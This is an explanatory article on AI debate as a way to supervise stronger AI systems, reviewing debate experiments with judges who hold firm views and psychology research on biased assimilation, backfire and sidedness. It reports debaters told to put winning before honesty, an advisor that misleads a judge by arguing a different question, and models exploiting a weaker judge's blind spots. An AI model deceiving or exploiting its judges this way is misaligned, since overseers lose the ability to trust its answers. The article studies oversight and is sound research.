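# AI debate on contested claims when judges already hold strong beliefs

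## What is AI debate, and what makes a claim contested?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks one of the answers. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all three then at OpenAI. (The same name also covers a family of methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Those methods have no judge, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps them apart from "judge-mediated" debate, the only kind at issue here.)

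A contested claim is a factual claim on which sections of the public hold strong opposing views, regardless of what experts think. Examples include the claims that masks stop the virus and that human activity warms the climate. Many tests of debate use questions on which the judge has no particular opinion, such as what happens in a story the judge has never read. Contested claims are harder because the judge often has an answer before the debate starts.

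### The premise

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, with people comparing outputs and training shifting the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Most people can recognise a backflip, for example, even though few could steer a robot through one. But raters may miss a flaw in the answer to a difficult question, and training then reinforces it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of problem once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks. As a remedy, they examine having a second, equally capable system point out the flaws.

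The second system can also be wrong or invent a flaw, so the first needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by carrying this sequence of replies to its end. In their game, both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, and that answer should be one it could have defended.

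"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge hears only this one exchange, not a full comparison of destinations. But because each debater chose the strongest reply available, the outcome is evidence about how the arguments they didn't make would have ended.

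Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. An example from arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, and the count for the upper half follows by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks out that half. They repeat the process on the half he picks, and after about twenty splits a single number remains, so the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice has to give a new false count at every step, while Bob only has to identify which count is false. Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory. Given perfect play, a judge who can check only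 quick steps can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is far larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check unaided.

Natural-language arguments do not split so neatly, and researchers have found several ways for the premise to fail. The best known is the *obfuscated argument*, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as a false argument in which the honest opponent can only guess which step is faulty. Theorists keep designing new rules to address these failures. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which could be complicated to find.

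The premise has held up less well in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which a weaker AI model judged stronger ones. The stronger models learned to point out mistakes and exploit the judge's blind spots considerably more easily than they learned to convince it of a true solution after the other side had offered a flawed derivation. This suggests that refuting a false claim and establishing a true one are separate skills.

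Even the best protocol only narrows the debate to a small disputed step, which the judge must then get right. Under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", Irving and colleagues ask what happens if one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Her opponent Bob's refutation may start from premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and because a debate follows only one line of argument, he may never get to argue for them. They hope debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people are above it.

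### One debate and one consultancy, step by step

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people with firm views on COVID-19. The judges first saw a claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, debater A spoke, then debater B, and then the judge wrote a comment or asked either of them a question. Afterwards the judge marked the claim again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the decision in writing. A session took about eleven minutes.

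Both debaters were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could quote from a pool of web sources, some factual and some misinformation. The judges had only the arguments and could not consult the sources. The researchers told the debaters to put winning before absolute honesty.

One judge with mainstream views, meaning views in line with scientific consensus, had to decide whether most people who recover from the coronavirus make antibodies. The judge began with "false", at confidence 61. Debater A, arguing for "true", cited a newspaper report that nearly everyone infected had developed them. Debater B countered with a study in which some patients had undetectable levels. In the second round, A pointed out that 94% of the patients in that study had raised antibody levels, which is surely "most". B then argued about how quickly antibodies fade, which the claim does not address. The judge ended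 on "true", at confidence 85. A change like this, from the wrong answer to the right one, is called a beneficial switch.

The comparison condition is consultancy, in which one AI advisor argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge questions the advisor before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst-case model of training on human ratings, in which a system learns to sound convincing whether or not it is right. Rahman and colleagues kept the three rounds and the before-and-after ratings from their debates but removed the opponent.

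In one consultancy session, a judge with skeptical views (views at odds with the consensus) began by accepting, at confidence 75, that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus, which the dataset labels true. The advisor, assigned to argue that the claim was false, addressed a different question, whether air conditioning is a main route of infection. The judge nearly caught this, asking whether air conditioners don't recirculate air that can contain the virus. The advisor granted the point but said that recirculating air does not prove infection. Nobody was there to object that the claim was about droplets. The judge finished on "false" at confidence 100, which is a harmful switch.

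An opponent does not always keep the judge from choosing the wrong answer. In another debate, over whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, the debater defending the answer the dataset labels correct conceded that men may start higher and argued that women's levels last longer. The judge, who had started with the right answer, thought this changed the subject and switched to the wrong one.

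*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, so neither had the advantage of speaking second. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The judge read the finished transcript without asking questions, and each person judged only one debate, so nothing could carry over between debates.

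These experiments depart from the original proposal in two ways. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, each system chooses its answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The experimenters instead assign opposite sides, so one debater always defends something false. They also have to simulate the gap in knowledge between judge and AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that they either hide information from the judge or use a judge weaker than the debaters, and that neither method closely matches a person overseeing a superhuman system. Rahman and colleagues withheld the sources, while Carro and colleagues chose strong debaters and topics few people know about.

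A debate also differs from a consultancy in that the judge hears both answers and the two sides can attack each other's cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two differences with a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments from two advisors, one for each answer, but neither advisor sees the other's case. Any gap in judge accuracy between this setup and a full debate comes from refutation.

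### Kinds of dispute

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists questions that debate might settle, such as what the solution to a system of equations is, where to eat tonight, and which of two immigration policies does more good. According to the paper, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer on the last two.

In some public controversies, the public disagrees while experts mostly agree. For example, most experts agree that hydroxychloroquine does not reliably help patients hospitalized with COVID-19. In others, the experts themselves disagree, as economists do about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. Some disputes are about values, so two people can accept the same forecasts about an immigration policy and still want different things from it. Real arguments mix these kinds of dispute. An argument about immigration involves both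 forecasts that could turn out wrong and a judgment about whose welfare counts.

Most experiments test claims on which the public disagrees but experts mostly agree, because the researchers need an answer key. Rahman and colleagues drew their 121 claims from a dataset that experts had labelled by checking claims against journal articles, and kept only those that could be verified with reliable sources. Carro and colleagues used topics, such as mirror life, that are obscure rather than disputed. Their judges may start with wrong beliefs, but they probably lack the loyalty that people feel towards a side in a public dispute.

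Debate's success on settled facts is little evidence that it will work on questions of value. Irving and colleagues remark that one can easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs in a photograph but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

### General and specific belief

A judge's general belief is an overall stance on a topic, and the specific belief is the judge's answer to the particular claim under debate. The general belief doesn't determine the specific one. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks do. A judge who trusts masks still has to decide whether this is true. Because the claim sounds slightly critical of masks, that judge may reject it, while a judge who thinks masks are useless may accept it and would be correct if the claim is true.

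Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by general belief, and the skeptical ones believed that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines or masks do not work. Before any AI input, these judges were almost as accurate on the specific claims as mainstream judges, at 59 to 62% compared with 63 to 64%. A judge classed as skeptical in that study was therefore not necessarily wrong about the claim being judged.

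Carro and colleagues built their claims so that a judge's general belief makes one specific answer seem more plausible. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find it natural that American policy in the 1970s only funded exploratory research, and odd that it restricted a working market. They call judges with the true general belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous". An erroneous judge's general belief is a reason to pick the wrong specific answer, and the mask skeptic may have no such reason.

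### Scoring the judge

Accuracy is the share of claims a judge gets right. With two possible answers, random guessing gives about 50%, which is called the chance line, and accuracy below it suggests that something is actively misleading the judge. This baseline is appropriate when a set has equal numbers of true and false claims. Rahman and colleagues balanced the claims for their human judges, but a further set of climate claims, which only AI models judged, had 146 true and 37 false. Answering "true" every time would score about 80% on that set.

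Differences in accuracy are in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 70% is ten points, or a relative gain of about 17%. Rahman and colleagues write these differences with a percent sign but mean percentage points.

Unlike accuracy, calibration takes into account how sure the judge was. It measures how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right on about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. To check calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

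The Brier score puts accuracy and confidence into one number. For each answer, take the stated probability p that it is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Here are two invented judges who give the same four answers:

| Claim | Answer | Judge A's confidence | Penalty | Judge B's confidence | Penalty |
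|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | right | 60% | 0.16 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.135 | | 0.25 |

Both judges are right three times out of four, but B is penalized for being certain of a wrong answer. A judge who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.5 squared, or 0.25, whether the answer is right or wrong. B does no better than that, despite being right more often. The judge who always says 50% and is right half the time is also perfectly calibrated, so a good calibration plot alone is weak evidence of a judge's skill.

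The 0.25 benchmark needs some care with real judges because it treats confidence as a probability. With two answers, nobody should be less than 50% sure of the one they chose, but people do report lower numbers on the 0-to-100 scale. One of Rahman and colleagues' judges called a false claim true at confidence 20, presumably meaning "I'm hardly sure". The formula gives that wrong answer a penalty of only 0.04, far less than the 0.25 it would give at 50%.

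## How do strong beliefs change the way people weigh evidence?

Judges with a firm view may find the debater on their own side more convincing than the arguments deserve. This is biased assimilation, accepting evidence that fits one's view and finding fault with evidence that does not. Judges may also come out of the debate surer of their original view, despite hearing good evidence against it. If judges on both sides do this, the debate drives them further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization. Experiments have repeatedly found biased assimilation, but it is much less clear how often it leads to polarization, or whether either is irrational.

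### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The studies used different methods: one compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared rates in neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the outcome.

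For each study, the student first read a card with only the result and rated how far it had changed their view. They then read a description of the method, with criticisms and replies. After that, they rated how convincing the study was, explained why in a short essay, and rated the change in their view again. All ratings ran from −8 to 8, and a positive change means more support for the death penalty.

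| | Students in favor | Students against |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in view, after the results of both studies | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Reported change in view, after the criticisms and replies | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, and each reported moving about a point and a half further in its own direction.

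When the students had read only a study's result, both groups moved towards it. The study that found deterrence raised support by 1.3 points among students in favor and 0.4 among those against, and the other study lowered it by 0.7 and 0.9. Students reported moving away from a study's conclusion only after they had read the criticisms and replies. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, takes this as a sign that people believe unwelcome evidence if they cannot refute it. This matters for AI debate because the debaters give every judge refutations.

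The evidence for polarization is weaker than the table suggests because Lord and colleagues never measured the students' attitudes before and after. They asked the students how much their attitudes had changed, which is hard to judge about oneself. A student who has just written an essay defending the death penalty may report having become more supportive when their attitude hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization in reported change on capital punishment in four follow-up studies. Studies that subtract an earlier rating from a later one mostly have not found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that people do go from a moderate position to an extreme one after seeing mixed evidence, but infrequently. They add that some apparent polarization is just people with no position adopting a moderate one.

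Guess and Coppock (2018) point out a more basic problem in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which is that the experiment had no control group. All the students saw the same mixture of evidence, so we can't tell how a different mixture would have affected them. In an appendix, Guess and Coppock (2020) report giving the same materials to 118 people online and getting the same pattern, with each group reporting a move of about three points in its own direction. They accept that the result replicates but doubt that it means people move away from evidence.

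### Motivated reasoning

The usual explanation for biased assimilation is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. On her account, people with directional goals search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they adopt it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, so they feel objective.

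Kunda tried to show that people's motives affect how they weigh evidence, separately from their prior beliefs. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine is risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women.

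Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. People who know before they see the evidence that they will have to justify their judgment to others think more carefully and make several common errors less often. Telling them afterwards has no effect. Rahman and colleagues asked their debate judges to explain each decision in writing, and Kunda's evidence suggests this would help most if the judges knew about it from the start.

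Asking people to be objective might not help much with political topics. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Taber and Lodge suspected that earlier researchers had used material too dry to provoke anyone, so they took their arguments from interest groups and party platforms.

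Taber and Lodge had students rate four arguments on each side of an issue. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent about 4 to 7 seconds longer on each opposing argument, an increase of 25 to 50%. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they commented far more on the opposing arguments, and nearly all of these comments were attacks. In another task, students could open eight of sixteen arguments, each marked with its source. The most knowledgeable chose their own side 70 to 75% of the time. A debate at least makes such selection harder, since the judge can't choose to hear only one debater.

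Taber and Lodge also found polarization, and they measured it better than Lord and colleagues did. Students answered the same six attitude questions before and after, and the researchers fitted a line predicting the later score from the earlier one. A slope above 1 means that differences between students grew. For the most knowledgeable third of the students who rated affirmative action arguments, the slope was 1.27. Students with weak views or little knowledge mostly did not polarize.

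This result comes from subgroups of only about 40 students each, and Taber and Lodge counted effects as significant at the lenient 10% level. Their experiments also lacked a group that answered the questions twice without reading any arguments. Still, it is probably the best evidence for the pessimistic view, and it applies to students with strong opinions and the knowledge to defend them, who resemble the judges one would worry about most.

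### Does evidence backfire?

The backfire effect, or backlash, occurs when evidence against a view strengthens it. If this tended to happen, letting an honest debater argue with a skeptical judge could be worse than doing nothing. In the best-known case, published by Nyhan and Reifler in 2010, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

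Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect in five experiments, with about 10,100 people and 52 issues, and could not find it reliably. Guess and Coppock count 36 versions of Nyhan and Reifler's test in this work, of which one backfired. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Wood and Porter said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side. They rejected the idea that facts regularly push people the wrong way, but did not want to discard the research on motivated reasoning.

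Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, this time randomly assigning people to different evidence. The first covered gun control, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The second used videos about the minimum wage. In the third, they returned to the death penalty and gave 686 people (the figure in the paper's later *Errata*) two reports each. Some people got two reports that found that executions deter crime, some got two that found that executions increase it, and others got a mixture or inconclusive reports.

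Of the 24 average effects estimated for people on one side or the other, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Seeing two reports in favor of deterrence instead of two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. In the gun control experiment, evidence against gun control lowered support for it by 7 to 8 percentage points among people who had favored it. So people who rate an opposing study as badly done can still learn from it.

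The minimum wage experiment came closest to a debate, because many participants watched one video from each side. Opinions were more spread out after one of the four pairings of videos than after neutral videos, with a standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.64 on a seven-point scale. This looks like polarization, but as Guess and Coppock note, it could also happen if everyone moved in the direction of the arguments and some moved further than others.

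Averages can hide a backfire effect in a minority of people, and Guess and Coppock accept that people might react differently in a heated argument than when reading a dry summary. They also cite two studies by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting vaccine myths made people who were wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and another in which messages about climate change backfired among Republicans. These are close to the topics in Rahman and colleagues' debates. But the vaccine studies found a backfire in willingness to get vaccinated, whereas a debate judge has to decide whether a factual claim is true. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026), a blog post drawing on a 2020 review, lists fifteen studies from 2013 to 2023 that found no backfire.

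### Does skill with numbers make things worse?

In 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment suggesting that being good at reasoning makes people better at defending their side. According to *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), about 1,100 participants looked at a table with four numbers. For some, the table showed how many people's rashes got better or worse with and without a skin cream. For others, it was about whether crime went up or down in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not.

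The task is harder than it looks. Suppose 25 people got better and 7 got worse with the cream, while 32 got better and 18 got worse without it. More people got better without the cream, but 78% of those who used it got better, compared with only 64% of those who didn't. Many people don't work out the percentages and choose the answer that seems right.

Kahan and colleagues asked people whether a gun ban had increased or reduced crime. Conservatives did better when the correct answer was that it had increased crime, and liberals did better when the correct answer was that it had reduced crime. People who were better with numbers were more biased by their politics, an effect the researchers called motivated numeracy. In a similar later study by Lind and colleagues, 69% of people got the answer right when it fitted their politics, compared with 51% when it did not.

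That last finding has not held up well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis before collecting data and failed to reproduce it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 746 Western Europeans and questions about immigration. They found the political bias again but no extra polarization among the highly numerate. Gustafsson and colleagues cite two more failures to replicate the finding and one study that points the other way. So judges chosen for their quantitative reasoning probably wouldn't be more partisan than others, though they might not be less partisan either.

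Making the evidence easier to read may work better. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people in Britain a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism, then showed it again with some help. Instructions for the calculation reduced the political bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. A debater could help a judge in the same way by doing the calculation instead of just quoting the raw numbers, though the opponent may then offer other figures that sound just as reasonable.

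### Prior belief without a motive

Liberals and conservatives differ both in what they want to be true about guns and in what they already believe. Someone with good reason to think that handgun bans reduce crime should be suspicious of a table that seems to show the opposite. In 2020, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that many designs in this field cannot separate the effects of motives from those of prior beliefs. Experimenters can't assign people a political side at random, so a difference between the sides may come from either or both. Kunda had conceded much of this in 1990, and said that the students in Lord and colleagues' experiment might just have found one of the studies they read less plausible. She still thought that motives mattered, because the few experiments that tried to rule out prior beliefs, including the one on caffeine, gave similar results.

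Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, can show how much prior belief could explain by itself. For example, a mainstream judge thinks the claim that masks reduce infections is 80% likely to be true, and a skeptical judge thinks it is 20% likely. A health agency then publishes a study finding that masks do reduce infections. Both judges give the study a 50% chance of being sound, and both assume that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound one half the time.

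If masks work, the chance of this finding is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If they don't, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The finding is therefore 2.33 times as likely if masks work, and each judge should multiply their odds by that number. The mainstream judge's odds rise from 4:1 to 9.3:1, or 90%. The skeptical judge's odds rise from 0.25:1 to 0.58:1, or 37%. They still disagree, but both judges' odds have risen by the same factor.

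The two judges also come to disagree about the quality of the study, though both gave it a 50% chance of being sound before they saw the result. For the mainstream judge, the overall probability of this finding was 0.62, of which 0.37 came from the possibility that the study was sound, so the probability that it is sound rises to 60%. For the skeptical judge, the figures are 0.38 and 0.13, and the probability falls to 34%. They disagree because they had different expectations about what a sound study would find, and this can happen even if neither wants a particular answer. Lord and colleagues' ratings show the same pattern, which occurs together with the parallel movement that Guess and Coppock found.

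The skeptical judge can still go wrong by counting the same prior belief twice. If this judge first marks the study down to 34% and then uses that figure to decide how far to move, the judge ends up at 30% instead of 37%. Taber and Lodge make a similar point when they say that Bayesian updating requires people to evaluate new evidence independently of their priors. But even a judge who makes this mistake moves towards the evidence.

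In this example, the judges move apart only if they disagree about how the agency behaves. The table keeps the same finding and changes only what the skeptical judge believes about the agency.

| Judge | Chance of the finding if masks work | Chance if they don't | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, gives the study a 50% chance of being sound | 70% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
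| Skeptical, also gives it 50% | 70% | 30% | 20% | 37% |
| Skeptical, gives it 20% and thinks the agency's unsound studies always favor masks | 98% | 82% | 20% | 23% |
| Skeptical, gives it 20% and thinks the agency rigs studies only to hide that masks don't work | 58% | 82% | 20% | 15% |

In the last row, an unsound study is equally likely to favor masks or not if they work, but always favors them if they don't. The skeptical judge therefore takes the agency's finding as a sign of a cover-up and becomes less confident that masks work, while the mainstream judge becomes more confident. Jern, Chang and Kemp argued more generally in 2014 that people can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence if they disagree about something else that affects its meaning. Guess and Coppock also accept that the Bayesian model allows this, and even backlash.

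The table may also help explain why backfire is rare. Ordinary distrust, as in the third row, makes the skeptical judge update more slowly, but still in the same direction. To update in the opposite direction, the judge has to think the finding is *more* likely if the claim is false, and most people probably don't think that about most sources. Bayes' rule does not determine whether the belief about the cover-up is itself reasonable.

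### What each account predicts for a debate

Suppose the mask claim is true and the skeptical judge watches a debate about it. If evidence polarizes people, as Lord and colleagues thought, the judge will use the opposing debater's criticisms to dismiss the honest debater and will finish more than 80% sure that the claim is false. Mainstream judges will become surer that it is true. Few judges will change sides, so accuracy will hardly change, but the skeptical judges' calibration will get worse.

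On Kunda's account, the outcome depends on whether the judge can still justify the answer they want after the honest debater has replied to the excuses. In consultancy, a judge who already favors the single advisor's answer has little motive to look for mistakes, and there is no opponent to point them out. If the advisor argues against the judge's view, the judge will probably look hard for mistakes without any help. This suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy should be largest when the advisor is wrong and the judge wants to agree.

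Under the Bayesian account with equal trust, both groups should move towards whichever side has the better evidence, but their accuracy might not improve at first. In the example, one study took the skeptical judge from 20% to 37%, so the judge would still wrongly answer "false", although the Brier penalty would fall from 0.64 to 0.40. A second, independent study with the same result would take the judge to 58% and change the answer. Experimenters who look only at accuracy could miss progress among people with strong priors.

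If the judges trust different sources, much depends on whom the debaters quote. Rahman and colleagues used copies of the same model on both sides, so a general distrust of AI should count against both debaters equally. But a skeptical judge may give no weight to a health agency that a mainstream judge trusts, so an honest debater would do better to quote a source the skeptic respects. An honest debater can also do harm by making a weak argument for a true claim. A judge who assumes that each debater is using its best argument may conclude that there is nothing better and believe the claim less.

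To find out which account is right, experimenters need to record judges' beliefs before and after the debate, as Rahman and colleagues did, instead of asking judges how much they changed. Separating motive from prior belief is harder because it requires judges who believe the same thing but have different stakes in it, like the men and women in the caffeine experiment. Carro and colleagues' erroneous judges provide part of this test, since they probably had no side to be loyal to. If they resisted correction as much as people with firm views on COVID-19 do, prior belief alone could explain the resistance.

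## Does hearing both sides change minds more than hearing one?

A debate presents the arguments for and against a judge's view together. Psychologists have studied a simpler version since the 1940s, in which a single speaker presents the arguments. They compare one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for the speaker's position, with two-sided messages, which also mention the opposing arguments. On average, the two are about equally persuasive. Two-sided messages are slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answer the opposing arguments, and slightly less persuasive if they don't.

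These experiments measure how far people moved towards the speaker's position, which may be wrong. A format that persuades more people therefore doesn't necessarily help a judge find the right answer.

### The wartime radio experiment

Early in 1945, the US Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic that the war would end soon, and ordered its staff to impress on them how much remained to be done. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists working for the War Department, used the length of the war as the topic of an experiment. They published it in 1949, and Schramm (1954) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. The topic suited them because there were arguments on both sides, although most military experts thought the evidence favored a long war.

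They made two radio programs in which a commentator argued that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The first ran for fifteen minutes and included only supporting arguments, such as the distances across the Pacific and the large part of the Japanese army that the Americans had not yet fought. The second added four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses, such as Japan's shipping losses, but the commentator still concluded that the war would be long.

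The soldiers first filled in what looked like a general War Department survey that included questions about the Pacific war. A week later, one platoon from each of eight companies heard the first program at its weekly orientation meeting, another platoon from each heard the second, and a third heard neither. All three groups then answered some of the same questions again. The forms were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as his date of birth and years of schooling. Only 625 men were present both times, 214 for each program and 197 in the control group.

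The researchers counted a man as having changed his mind if his estimate of how long the Pacific war would last moved by half a year or more. For each group, they took the percentage who moved to a longer estimate and subtracted the percentage who moved to a shorter one. They then subtracted the same figure for the control group, which removed the effect of that week's war news.

Both programs changed many minds, and overall they were about equally effective. But among men who had expected a war of less than two years, a net 48% moved to a longer estimate after the two-sided program, compared with 36% after the one-sided program. The one-sided program worked better on men who already agreed with the commentator, at 52% compared with 23%. The two-sided program also did better among high school graduates, and the one-sided program did better among the rest. The table combines the two factors.

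| | Net % moving to a longer estimate, one-sided program | Net %, two-sided program |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who expected a short war | 30 | 44 |
| Graduates who expected a long war | 39 | 54 |
| Non-graduates who expected a short war | 44 | 51 |
| Non-graduates who expected a long war | 64 | −3 |

The two-sided program did better in three of the four groups, so the only evidence here for one-sided messages comes from the non-graduates who already agreed. About half the men had not graduated and about a quarter expected a long war, which leaves roughly 27 men per program in that group. Hovland and colleagues put the odds of such a large gap arising by chance at less than one in 100, but warned that the small groups made the figures unstable. They suspected that some of these men had never considered the arguments for a short war until the commentator mentioned them.

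Neither program mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on it. Less than a week before the men heard the programs, the Soviets had announced that they would not renew their nonaggression pact with Japan. Asked which important facts were missing, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided program listed Russian help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided program. Among optimists who had been counting on that help, 37% of those who heard the two-sided program thought it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% of those who heard the one-sided program. Hovland and colleagues concluded that listeners accept an openly one-sided talk as a case for one point of view, but expect a speaker who covers both sides to include every important argument.

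Japan announced its surrender a little over three months after Germany's defeat, so the commentator was wrong. The men who lengthened their estimates had moved away from the truth, so the more persuasive program did more harm.

### Resistance to later arguments

Hearing the other side may also affect whether a new belief lasts. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, describes an experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) in which listeners heard either a one-sided or a two-sided argument that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of the listeners heard a case for the opposite conclusion, which expanded on the arguments in the two-sided version and added new material. The researchers then asked everyone for their opinion again.

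Among people who heard no opposing case, it made no difference which version they had started with. Among those who did, people who had started with the two-sided version held on to their new opinion better. Cohen compares this to inoculation, in which a weak dose of the opposing arguments prepares people for a stronger one. He also reports a different explanation from the psychologist Leon Festinger, that the two-sided version may have made the topic seem controversial, so people discussed it with friends during the week and those conversations anchored their opinions.

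Rahman and colleagues recorded their judges' final answers as soon as the session ended, so they couldn't have detected an effect like this. A skeptical judge who accepts a claim after a consultancy may give it up after reading one article against it, whereas a judge who accepted it after a debate has already heard some of the objections. If that is right, a test that stops at the end of the session understates the benefit of debate. But inoculation would protect false beliefs too. The listeners who resisted best were holding on to a false belief, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

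### Refuting the other side and merely mentioning it

Cohen observed that these early results left open how a speaker should introduce opposing arguments and how far to refute them. Later researchers found that how the speaker handles these arguments matters more than whether the speaker mentions them. In a *refutational* two-sided message, the speaker raises an objection and explains what is wrong with it, while in a *nonrefutational* one the speaker only mentions it, as when an advertiser admits that a product is expensive.

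*Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) compared the three kinds of message using 17 different texts, so that the result would not depend on any one text. Refutational messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. Allen's 1991 *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, which statistically pooled earlier experiments, found the same order. Allen had also predicted, in line with the wartime experiment, that the best format would depend on whether the audience already agreed with the speaker, but the pooled results did not support this.

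The largest meta-analysis is by Daniel O'Keefe (1999). *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives his averages as correlations, where 0 means that two-sided and one-sided messages are equally persuasive. In 42 studies, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, two-sided messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05. If half of all listeners are persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 means that the refutational message persuades about 54 people in 100 and the one-sided message about 46. The advantage of refutational messages comes from studies on topics other than advertising, in which they also made the speaker more credible. There were too few studies of refutational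 advertisements to draw a conclusion about them.

Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising studies found that admitting a product's drawbacks makes the advertiser more believable. This finding is less useful for contested claims because people seldom have strong beliefs about products such as toothpaste, and the advertiser doesn't face an opponent who can reply.

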